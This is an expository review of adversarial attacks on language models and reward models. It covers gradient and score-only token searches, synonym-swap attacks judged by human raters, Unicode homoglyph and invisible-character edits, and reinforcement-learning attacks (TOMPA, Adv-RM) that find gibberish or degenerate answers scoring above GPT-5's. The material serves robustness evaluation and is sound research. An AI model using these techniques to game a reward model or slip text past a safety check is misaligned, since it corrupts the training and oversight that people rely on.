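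In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single free embedding to change how a reasoning model behaved, then replaced it with the nearest token's embedding. This typically returned the attack's loss, a measure of how far it is from its goal, to about its level before optimisation. The nearest token was usually further away than the optimised embedding could be moved without the attack failing. They tried adding noise during the optimisation, to find an embedding that would still work after being moved further, and also repeatedly rounding to the nearest token. Neither method fully prevented the increase in loss.

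Someone who can only type may be unable to enter a successful sequence of real tokens. A search might choose the tokens "car" and "pet" side by side, but the software may convert the typed word "carpet" into the single token "carpet". *AdversariaLLM* tested 750,000 candidate texts from GCG and found that existing checks had missed some of these unreachable sequences in 94% of the runs, although they made up only about 2% of the candidates. This obstacle needn't affect a policy in training, because a reward model with the same vocabulary can receive the policy's tokens directly.

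### Searching with scores alone

The simplest search that needs no gradient picks a position and a new token at random, scores the result and keeps the change if the score goes up. If one swap in a thousand raises the score, the attacker finds one after about a thousand forward passes on average. Beam searches keep several partly edited texts, so one bad early choice doesn't ruin the attempt. Evolutionary searches also combine parts of different texts.

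Much of the work on score-only search has the harmless purpose of finding instructions that help a language model perform a task. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) surveys these methods. In some, a language model writes the candidates. OPRO, for example, gives a language model earlier instructions and their scores, and the model proposes new ones. EvoPrompt maintains a population of instructions and evolves it.

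A language model proposes fluent text, so the search wastes no effort on nonsense, and one proposal can change twenty words in a coordinated way. It could replace "always safe" with "rarely harmful" in a single step. But as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out in *TROPT*, the search can't find inputs that the proposing model wouldn't write, and a value model's worst errors may lie in strange, disfluent strings of tokens.

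A small experiment in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) compared ways of searching for better prompts on harmless tasks, with a second language model as the judge. Asking for a single improved instruction almost never helped. Beam search consistently beat a random walk on the development set, although it kept only two candidates and went only two steps deep. The judge, which acted as a value model, was unreliable. Even this small search ended up favoring what the judge rated highly over correct answers, though nobody had set out to attack the judge.

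### A test with known answers

By 2023, researchers had tried several text searches on chat models trained to be polite, and most attempts had failed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the models were robust or the searches were weak. To find out, they built test cases that were certain to have a solution.

Carlini and colleagues worked with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the likely continuation is a closing bracket. They took many snippets from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded GPT-2's continuation. They chose continuations that appeared about once in a million tries. The attacker's task was to find any sequence of 2 to 20 tokens that produced the chosen continuation.

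Brute force passes every test because the experimenters used it to find the solutions. ARCA, a refinement of HotFlip's approach and the best text attack they tried, passed 11.1% of the tests, and GBDA passed 3.1%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

GBDA had been highly effective against news classifiers, but that task was much easier. A news classifier chooses among four labels, and the attack succeeds if it produces any of the three wrong ones. Forcing a continuation that would normally appear once in a million tries requires about 20 bits of control, and the attacker could change only text separated from the continuation by a fixed snippet. A value model that gives a yes-or-no verdict is closer to the news classifier in this respect.

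Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept pictures. They began with a picture of random pixels and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps, with no real limit on how far the picture could change. On all four models, every attempt made the model produce a chosen offensive phrase. That success rate is far higher than 11.1%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models, the targets and the amount of input all differed. Fort's experiment with tokens and embeddings on a single model is better evidence about the difference between discrete and continuous input.

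The tests on GPT-2 show more generally that a failed search is weak evidence of robustness unless the search is known to be good at finding bad inputs when they exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a value model has a certain kind of bad input, and runs an attack that finds such inputs 11.1% of the time when they exist. If the attack fails, the probability that a bad input exists falls only to 47%. If the attack had a 95% detection rate, the probability would fall to 5%.

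An evaluator could measure a detection rate for a reward model in much the same way. They could score a million random edits of an answer, set aside the few with wrongly high scores, and see whether the attack finds anything with an equally inflated score without access to those edits. This would test the search only on errors common enough for random edits to find, so it would provide little evidence about how well the search finds rarer ones.

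Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make these chat models misbehave, because the models were weak against attacks through continuous inputs and text searches were missing solutions known to exist. The rounding problem weakens the first reason, since a bad embedding may have no nearby token with the same effect. The second reason shows that the searches were poor, but not whether any text would make the chat models misbehave. Later text searches, including GCG, confirmed the conjecture by getting past the safety training of many chat models.

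### Text searches at equal cost

For years, teams claimed that each new search method beat its predecessors, but they tested on different models and with different amounts of computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 methods under the same conditions, allowing each run up to 3 × 10^17 FLOPs. In the 8-billion-parameter example, that would be enough to score about 190,000 texts, or about 1.5% of the possible single-token swaps.

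The main task was to make a language model begin its reply with a given text, and the researchers ranked the methods by how close each came. With 14 methods, a difference in average rank of more than 1.48 was statistically significant.

| Method | How it picks swaps | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient shortlist with a different way of sampling candidates, then exact scores | about 3 |
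| MAC | Gradient shortlist that also uses gradients from earlier steps, then exact scores | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, then exact scores | about 4.5 |
| RAL | As PAL, but with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |

HotFlip came last by a significant margin, as expected, because it never checks its predictions. GBDA and another relaxation method did worse than most of the other methods, and so did the beam searches, though some of those stopped before using a tenth of their budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on models that search engines use to match documents to queries and found a similar ranking (correlation 0.94), so the result doesn't seem specific to chat models.

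The most important result for value models is that RAL matched GCG, even though RAL chooses which swaps to consider at random and GCG uses the gradient. Most of GCG's power must therefore come from scoring real texts and keeping the best. The gradient still helps, because PAL did significantly better than RAL, its version without gradients. But a developer who keeps a reward model's weights secret and lets others see its scores removes only part of the attacker's advantage.

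RAL needed detailed numerical output from the model because it works by detecting small improvements. A system that returned only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would give an attacker much less information per query. That defence is not available when the attacker is a policy in training, because training normally relies on the detailed score.

The methods are also improving quickly. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. The task was to find 15 tokens that make a model write 10 randomly chosen tokens, using at most 10^17 FLOPs. Solutions should exist, since an instruction to repeat the target could work. The best new algorithm reached about a tenth of the loss of the best older method, even after automatic tuning had tried 100 settings for each of 25 older methods. The agents' algorithms also beat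 the older ones on new targets and across five models.

Most of this progress came from recombining and tuning known techniques, and new ideas were rare. The older searches could therefore have been much stronger using techniques that already existed. If the standard attacks of a few years ago failed on a text model, that was weak evidence that the model was robust.

The same caution applies to results that seem to show text is safe when the attacker must preserve its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a classifier of film reviews by swapping whole words, allowing only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The strict rules may explain the low success rate, but so may the small number of swaps and the use of HotFlip's search, the weakest in the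 2026 comparison. Guo and colleagues later replaced the strict rules with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning, and did not limit how many words could change. Their attack reduced the accuracy of three models from 88–94% to between 0.1% and 7.6% on a different set of longer film reviews.

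## What a text edit does to meaning

A text attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which edits the attacker could make. Write *s(x)* for a value model's score of a text *x*, and *r(x)* for the reference judgment. In a constrained attack, the attacker starts from *x* and looks for an edited text *x′* such that

*s(x′)* is far from *s(x)*, while *r(x′)* = *r(x)*.

For text, someone has to check the second condition edit by edit.

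### One word can reverse the right verdict

Suppose a value model scores "He left the dog in the car with the windows open" as acceptable. An attacker changes "open" to "closed", and the score falls sharply. The edit replaces only one token, but the dog may now overheat, so the model is right to lower its score. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) similarly notes that a model can be entirely correct to change its output when an edit negates a phrase.

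Value judgments are especially exposed to this problem because they often depend on a single word.

| Original sentence | One-word edit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "She broke the vase accidentally." | "deliberately" | Intent |
| "He took her bike with permission." | "without" | Consent |
| "I told the buyer everything about the damp." | "nothing" | Negation |
| "Give the toddler one tablet." | "ten" | Quantity |

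Text attacks are usually tested on film reviews. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to show it in several places, so readers can often still tell after one word changes. Most of the human studies below used reviews, but edits probably reverse the right verdict more often in moral scenarios.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack on text as a change that fools the model and satisfies certain linguistic constraints. The paper lists four kinds of constraint: the edit may have to keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, leave most characters unchanged, or look unaltered to a reader. Which constraints apply depends on what the attacker wants.

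An adversarial edit to a value model's input must leave the reference judgment unchanged, and preserving the meaning only approximates this requirement. Changing "He stole her bike" to "He stole her laptop" alters the meaning but not the verdict. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the right answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in the input to a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Style matters for reward models too, because people's preferences between answers partly depend on it. A reward model should therefore score a good answer lower after a clumsy rewording.

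### Substitutes for an invisible change

The closest match to an invisible change in a picture is an edit that changes the character codes but leaves the displayed text looking the same. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read computer code, describes several such edits. An attacker can replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet (such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a"), insert an invisible character, or store a passage backwards and add a control character that makes it display in the right order.

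These edits disrupt the step that splits text into tokens. As *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains, the model then receives a marker for an unknown word or a series of wrong word pieces. An attacker could use this to hide "without" in "He took her bike without permission" from a value model, while anyone reading the sentence on a screen would still see it. The reference judgment therefore stays the same, and nobody has to check it, as with small pixel changes.

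Unlike small pixel changes, these edits are fairly easy to remove. Software can delete invisible characters and convert look-alikes to ordinary letters before the model receives the text, and the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of characters, publishes a table of look-alikes. Cleaning needs some care, because Arabic and Hebrew text can legitimately contain direction controls, and some characters resemble each other without being identical. Leaving the job to the model would be risky. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models recognize some look-alikes but not others, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

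Misspellings are visible, but readers easily correct "blaech" to "bleach", so a few of them usually leave the meaning intact. A spelling checker can also reverse many of them. A misspelling that forms another word is more likely to change the meaning. "He did not agree" is one letter away from "He did now agree", and a spelling checker would accept both.

Synonym swaps are the most studied kind of text edit. An attacker collects possible replacements for each word and filters them, typically by requiring that the old and new words, or the old and new sentences, have similar embeddings. This is unreliable because embeddings partly reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that many published adversarial examples had changed the meaning of the original text, and proposed a similarity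 filter that is better at recognising antonyms.

Even a dictionary of synonyms is an unreliable source of replacements, because most words have several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database of English word senses, lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend" and "urge" for another, but "I highly urge it" doesn't work as praise for a film. They examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the original text, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense of the word.

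Chiang and Lee also looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in a set of embeddings that researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. WordNet listed none of the neighbours as antonyms, but on average it listed only about one of the 30 as a synonym in any sense, and about 27 had no listed relation to the original word. These figures somewhat understate how many neighbours are acceptable replacements, since WordNet doesn't list every one and software identified the word senses.

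Inserting irrelevant text keeps every original word, but someone still has to judge whether the text is irrelevant. Adding "The sky was blue that day" to an account of a theft shouldn't affect the verdict, but adding "The owner had asked him to collect it" should. With reward models, irrelevant text usually makes the answer worse, so the reference judgment changes. That makes errors easier to identify, because a score that rises after someone adds nonsense to an answer is wrong however strictly one defines meaning.

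### How readers judge synonym swaps

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with their neighbours in the adjusted embeddings until a classifier changes its label. Human judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and attacked texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed on 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference.

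Morris and colleagues suspected that the edits were worse than such figures implied. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, showed each original beside its edited version with the differences highlighted, and asked ten people whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 that means "agree". One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

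Morris and colleagues point out that people readily call two texts "similar" if most of the words match, even when the meanings differ. An evaluator who asks about similarity may therefore get much higher ratings than one who asks about meaning.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps, shown with a few surrounding words. They tested 100 swaps from each of four attacks and counted a swap as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree" that it kept the meaning). The acceptable share was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, but such words can change the meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "delicious" in "The food was delicious."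 BAE also required the original and edited sentences to have very similar embeddings, which evidently didn't help much.

An attack usually changes several words. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being acceptable, two swaps are both acceptable 5.8% of the time and three are all acceptable 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the number of words each attack changed and estimated that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks kept the meaning. This is an extrapolation, because nobody rated the complete texts. The standard is also strict, since one bad swap disqualifies a whole review even if it has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the product.

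*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest of these surveys, measured labels as well as meaning. In it, 378 people assessed more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks produced the edited reviews, all of which fooled a classifier. Participants saw original and edited reviews in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it.

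Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited reviews. Accuracy on the edited reviews varied widely by attack. It was 55.4% for BAE and another attack called CLARE, little better than guessing, but between 84% and 88% for TextFooler and three others, with no significant difference from the originals. Participants suspected alteration in 60.33% of the edited reviews and 21.43% of the originals. When they saw both versions together, they rated how well the edits preserved the meaning at only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

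Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the share of words an attack changed had no effect on whether readers still gave the right label. On this evidence, a limit on the number of changed words provides no guarantee comparable to that of the limit *e* on pixel changes, even though it looks like the natural counterpart.

The results for TextFooler show how much depends on what evaluators ask.

| Source | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler |
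|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Whether the film review is positive or negative | 92% agreement with the original's label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the review is positive or negative | 85.9% correct |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether all the changes together keep the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether each swap keeps the meaning | 24% of swaps; an estimated 4% of complete texts |

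These results are compatible because TextFooler often damages the meaning of a review while leaving it clear whether the reviewer liked the film. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, also treats keeping the label as only a narrow part of keeping the meaning.

A newer check gave results closer to the stricter ones. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a shared task on attacking text classifiers. Human judges found that only 11% of the entry's adversarial examples preserved the meaning, far below what the automatic scores suggested. The paper attributes part of the gap to an automatic measure that compares long texts sentence by sentence and averages the scores. If nine unchanged sentences score 1 and a tenth, now stating the opposite, scores 0.2, the average is still 0.92.

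### Success rates when readers must agree

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that its edits kept the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The target was BERT, a language model that researchers often retrain as a classifier.

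| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two tests of logical inference, the attack success rate fell from about 95% to 7% on one and 15% on the other. The filter on individual words mattered most. Removing it brought the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made little difference.

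A weak search could also explain such a drop, so Morris and colleagues repeated the test on short film reviews with the genetic algorithm. It queried the classifier about 4,400 times per review, compared with 27 for TextFooler's method, and succeeded only slightly more often (12.0% versus 10.6%). The rules therefore seem to have been the main obstacle, at least for synonym swaps.

In one striking example among the remaining successes, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's classification from negative to positive. The table may also undercount valid attacks, because Hauser and colleagues found that such strict filters reject many swaps that readers would accept. Swapping single words is also a restrictive way to rephrase a text, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform on full paraphrases that keep the meaning.

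Combining the studies gives a rough idea of TextFooler's success on short film reviews under different rules.

| What the edit must preserve | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only what TextFooler's own filters require | 87% |
| The reader's positive or negative label | about 74% |
| The meaning, on average, using stricter filters | 11% |
| The meaning, in every single swap | about 3% |

The 74% is the original success rate multiplied by the share of edited texts that passed in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. The 3% uses the share from Hauser and colleagues' estimate instead. Those studies used partly different models and data, so both figures are approximate.

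A value model that gives a simple verdict only has to get the label right, so most of TextFooler's successes were real errors by the classifier. The low meaning ratings are not evidence that the classifier was robust. The stricter rules are more relevant to a reward model, since its score should also reflect clarity and wording.

### Measuring a model against a stand-in for the reader

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second model to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use such a model to define how attackable a target model is at a particular text. Their attacker may use any paraphrase within a distance *h* of the original, as measured by the second model, and tries to move the target model's internal vector as far as possible.

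Since text doesn't vary continuously, they approximate small changes in wording with a list of continuous coordinates, *u*. For small changes, the target's vector moves by *Mu* and the stand-in's vector moves by *Pu*, where the matrices *M* and *P* hold the two models' sensitivities to each coordinate. The attackability index is the largest possible ratio of the squared movements:

λ = max over *u* of |*Mu*|² / |*Pu*|².

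This number, λ, is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the matrices *M*ᵀ*M* and *P*ᵀ*P*. In this approximation, the attacker can move the target's vector by at most *h* · √λ.

Suppose there are only two ways to reword a sentence, and they move each model's vector in perpendicular directions. Making the sentence more formal moves the target by 2 and the stand-in by 1, so the squared ratio is 4. Reordering its clauses moves the target by 1 and the stand-in by 0.1, so the squared ratio is 100. The index is the larger of these, 100, and with *h* = 0.05 the attacker can move the target's vector by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

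A large movement changes the verdict only if it crosses the target's decision boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore calculate another ratio, σ, which counts only movement towards or away from the boundary and can never exceed λ. If the original text's vector is a distance *g* from the boundary, the attacker can flip the verdict with any budget *h* greater than *g*/√σ. For example, if reordering the clauses moves the vector straight towards a boundary 0.3 away, a budget just over 0.03 is enough.

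Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral, with a Sentence-BERT model as the stand-in. For generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, λ was typically about 30 times σ, so most of the sensitivity that λ measured was irrelevant to FinBERT's verdicts. The budget *g*/√σ was more useful. Given one sentence with a verdict-flipping paraphrase within a typical distance and one without, it identified the more vulnerable sentence 91% of the time. It was much worse at predicting how many verdicts would flip. According to the approximation, an attacker could flip about 97% of them at the largest budgets, but the generated paraphrases flipped at most 39%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the limited set of paraphrases and partly to the approximation.

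This test can't establish whether the stand-in's measure of similarity matches a reader's judgment of meaning, because the same Sentence-BERT model both filtered the paraphrases for closeness and supplied the distances in the measure. If a paraphrase that reversed the meaning had passed the filter, the resulting flip would have counted as a correct prediction of vulnerability.

The dog in the car shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. Suppose that changing "open" to "closed" moves a value model's vector by 0.8. If the stand-in's vector moves by only 0.02, the squared ratio is 1,600, and the value model looks extremely vulnerable. If the stand-in's vector also moves by 0.8, the ratio is 1. The value model's vector moves by the same amount in both cases, and it should move. If the stand-in's vector doesn't move at all, the ratio is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prevent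 this by adding a small constant to the stand-in's squared sensitivities, and their results were stable when they varied the constant a hundredfold. But that stability cannot show whether the stand-in has missed a real difference in meaning.

A stand-in can also be too sensitive. If it reacts strongly to harmless changes of tone, it will place many valid paraphrases outside the permitted distance and make the value model look safer than it is. Evaluators could check for both problems by repeating the calculation with several stand-ins and asking people to rate the paraphrases with the highest ratios. *Adversarial Gain* proposed an earlier measure that compares the change in a model's output with the change in meaning, and it similarly depends on an embedding distance.

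### Attackers who needn't keep the meaning

The low success rates under strict rules suggest that the need to preserve what a reader understands limits constrained attacks. But these rates come from synonym swaps against an old model.

An attacker who only wants a wrongly high score can benefit from changing the meaning. Suppose a value model gives "He took her bike with permission" a high score, and the score barely changes when "without" replaces "with". The attacker now has a sentence about theft with a high score. A test for constrained attacks would not flag this edit, because the score barely changed, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's measure would also give it a low ratio.

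An edit that changes a text's meaning isn't a valid constrained attack, but it can still expose an error. Morris and colleagues quote a review that calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT became 99.8% confident that the review was positive. The edit altered the meaning, but the new review still calls the film ho-hum, so BERT's near-certainty is hard to justify. To find such errors in a reward model, evaluators should have people rate the edited text without seeing the original.

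## Attacks on reward models that read text

Public tests of reward models contain pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer is better. An attacker can keep editing the worse answer until the reward model scores it above the better one. The edits may change the answer's meaning, as long as it is still the worse of the two.

### Editing a rejected answer until it wins

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran this attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test that pairs each prompt with one good ("chosen") answer and three worse ("rejected") answers. They left out any prompt on which one of their models already made a mistake, so the reward model began with all 300 comparisons right.

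The attack is a beam search that keeps 16 versions of a rejected answer. At each of up to 512 steps, it makes 16 edited variants of every version, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16. The edits come from three sources.

| Source of the edits | Access needed | Success rate | Average steps | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters and words | Scores | 93.3% | 97.9 | about 68 |
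| Token swaps ranked by the gradient, as in HotFlip | Weights | 95.3% | 93.8 | about 73 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model that fills in blanks | Scores | 99.3% | 48.6 | about 45 |

The published averages count each failed attack as 512 steps. The last column gives the average for successful attacks only, with the number of failures calculated from the success rates.

Access to the weights barely helped the attacker. Gradient-ranked swaps succeeded only slightly more often than random typing errors, and took slightly longer when they did. The language model's suggestions worked best and required about 12,400 scorings per answer (256 × 48.6). A processor running 10^14 operations per second could score a 500-token answer that many times in about six minutes.

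A single gradient step can be enough to fool an image classifier. By contrast, keeping the reward model's weights secret would have blocked only one of the three attacks here, and not the most effective one. This agrees with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that a search with randomly chosen candidates matched GCG, which uses gradients to choose them.

Gradients are more useful against some other text models. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on a retriever, a model that search engines use to find documents matching a query. The gradient-ranked swaps needed 16.2 steps on average, while the language model's suggestions needed 33.9. One plausible reason is that a retriever mainly measures whether a passage is about the right subject, which a few words can change. A reward model scores the answer as a whole, so a token ranked highly by gradient may damage fluency enough to lower the score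 overall. The language model's suggestions avoid most of that damage because they fit the surrounding words.

Edits made without a search rarely raise a reward model's score. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a chosen answer, the reward model's score rose in 2.33% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the retriever. But an attacker can try many sentences, and at that rate about two in every hundred would raise the score, though the successes may be concentrated in a few answers.

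More training data slowed attacks but didn't prevent them. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of leading reward models, was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its 3-billion-parameter version started from the same language model as the reward model in the table. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded on 89.7% of the answers, but took an average of 180 steps instead of 48.6. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version was easier to attack with all three kinds of edit.

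All these rates depend on how long the attacker searches. Random changes beat the retriever 72% of the time with 64 candidates per step and at most 128 steps, and 99.7% of the time with the full budget.

### Whether the edited answers were still worse

Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful when the edited version of the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen answer. They report no check that the edited answers were still worse, and in one of their examples the edits may have improved the answer. The prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected answer complies. After 195 swaps suggested by the language model, the end of the rejected answer warns against sharing such content and describes generating it as illegal.

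The edited text is garbled and its first five steps are intact, so the refusal is still clearly better. But the edits did move the answer towards a refusal, so the reward model was right to raise its score somewhat. Any search that follows the score will find real improvements as well as errors, because a good reward model scores real improvements higher. Edits suggested by a language model are especially likely to be real improvements, since they put real words in sensible places. The 99.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often the attack exposed a real error.

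The random changes are better evidence because scrambling letters is very unlikely to correct a wrong fact, although it can make a harmful answer less harmful by making it unreadable. A few readers could have settled the question by comparing a sample of the winning edits with the chosen answers.

### Gibberish found from scores alone

A search can avoid this problem by producing text that nobody could mistake for an answer. Zhang and colleagues do this with TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attack policy. TOMPA's meaningless strings outscored GPT-5's answers.

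Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a language model already produces occasionally. Because the model starts out writing fluent text, it would probably never produce the strange strings on which a reward model may be most wrong. TOMPA therefore puts a fixed translation table between the language model and the reward model.

In one version, the table shuffles the vocabulary at random, so when the policy outputs "the dog barked", the reward model might receive "invoice }; Tuesday". In the other version, the two models have different vocabularies, and the attack passes the policy's token numbers to the reward model unchanged. Token number 5,000 in the policy's vocabulary becomes whatever token has that number in the reward model's.

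For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the attack translates and scores them. It then computes each response's advantage,

*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *R* is the response's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If four responses score −20, −18, −18 and −16, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. All four scores are dreadful, but the policy still learns to write more like the last one. It can therefore start far below any real answer and climb.

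Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the policy from moving far from its original writing. Because the translation table never changes, it affects only where the search begins, and TOMPA amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a policy that starts out writing scrambled text.

The attacks targeted two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. The trained policies were then tested on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each.

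| Text | Llama version: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen version: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| TOMPA, unchanged token numbers | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response to the Llama version mixed programming terms, such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

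The usual training method for reward models gives these differences a meaning. It fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A))).

Taken literally, the table's average lead of 26.3 points means a reader would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish about once in 260 billion comparisons.

The reward model scores most gibberish low, and the training found rare exceptions. None of the 800 strings of random tokens beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama version. Scrambled fluent text did even worse than random tokens, averaging −18.15 before training, and only 9 of the 800 shuffled responses succeeded. The random-token results rule out the simpler explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data, the way Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier gave confident labels to random noise. If it did,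 an attacker would not need to search.

The winning strings repeat a few fragments many times, while random tokens hardly repeat at all. Scoring another baseline, made of random fragments in repeated patterns, would have let Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

They did test the effect of length, for the attack on the Llama version that leaves token numbers unchanged, by cutting the responses off at different points and scoring what remained. Even with 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.48. With all 2,048 tokens, it jumped to more than 30.

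Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on the length of the sequence. But cutting the last 256 tokens also changes how the response ends, so the content of those tokens might matter. Removing tokens from the beginning would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a limit of 1,792 tokens would be a doubtful defence. The policy received scores only for complete responses, so it wasn't trained to make shorter ones score well, and an attacker could retrain it under the new limit.

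### A different weakness in each model

A developer could remove most gibberish with a simple fluency check. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for answers that a language model could write without a translation table. Their attack, Adv-RM, also trains a policy by reinforcement learning. Unlike gibberish, ordinary text isn't always bad, so the training needs some sign that an answer is poor.

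Adv-RM gets this sign from a second reward model. Write *s*₁ for the target's score and *s*₂ for the second model's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy's reward for an answer is

*s*₁ − *λs*₂ if *s*₁ > *T*, and *s*₁ − *C* otherwise.

*T* is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary language model's answers to the same prompt. The constant *C* makes any answer that scores below *T* worth less than any answer that scores above it. The weight *λ* was between 8 and 12.

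With *λ* = 10 and *T* = 0, an answer that scores 2 on both models gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model gets 1 + 30 = 31. The policy therefore learns to write answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low. In a simulation, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

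Disagreement between two reward models only sometimes indicates a bad answer. The same simulation used a larger reward model to provide the "true" quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for answers from the attack, where the models disagreed much more.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge the results without telling them which method had produced each answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that people considered worse. For comparison, the researchers tried TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

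| Target | Parameters | Answers it overrated | Adv-RM success | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | Long texts with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Each rate comes from only 50 samples, so the difference between the two Nemotron models could easily be due to chance. The errors also differ in severity, since an answer without punctuation may still be useful but one that only repeats the question is not.

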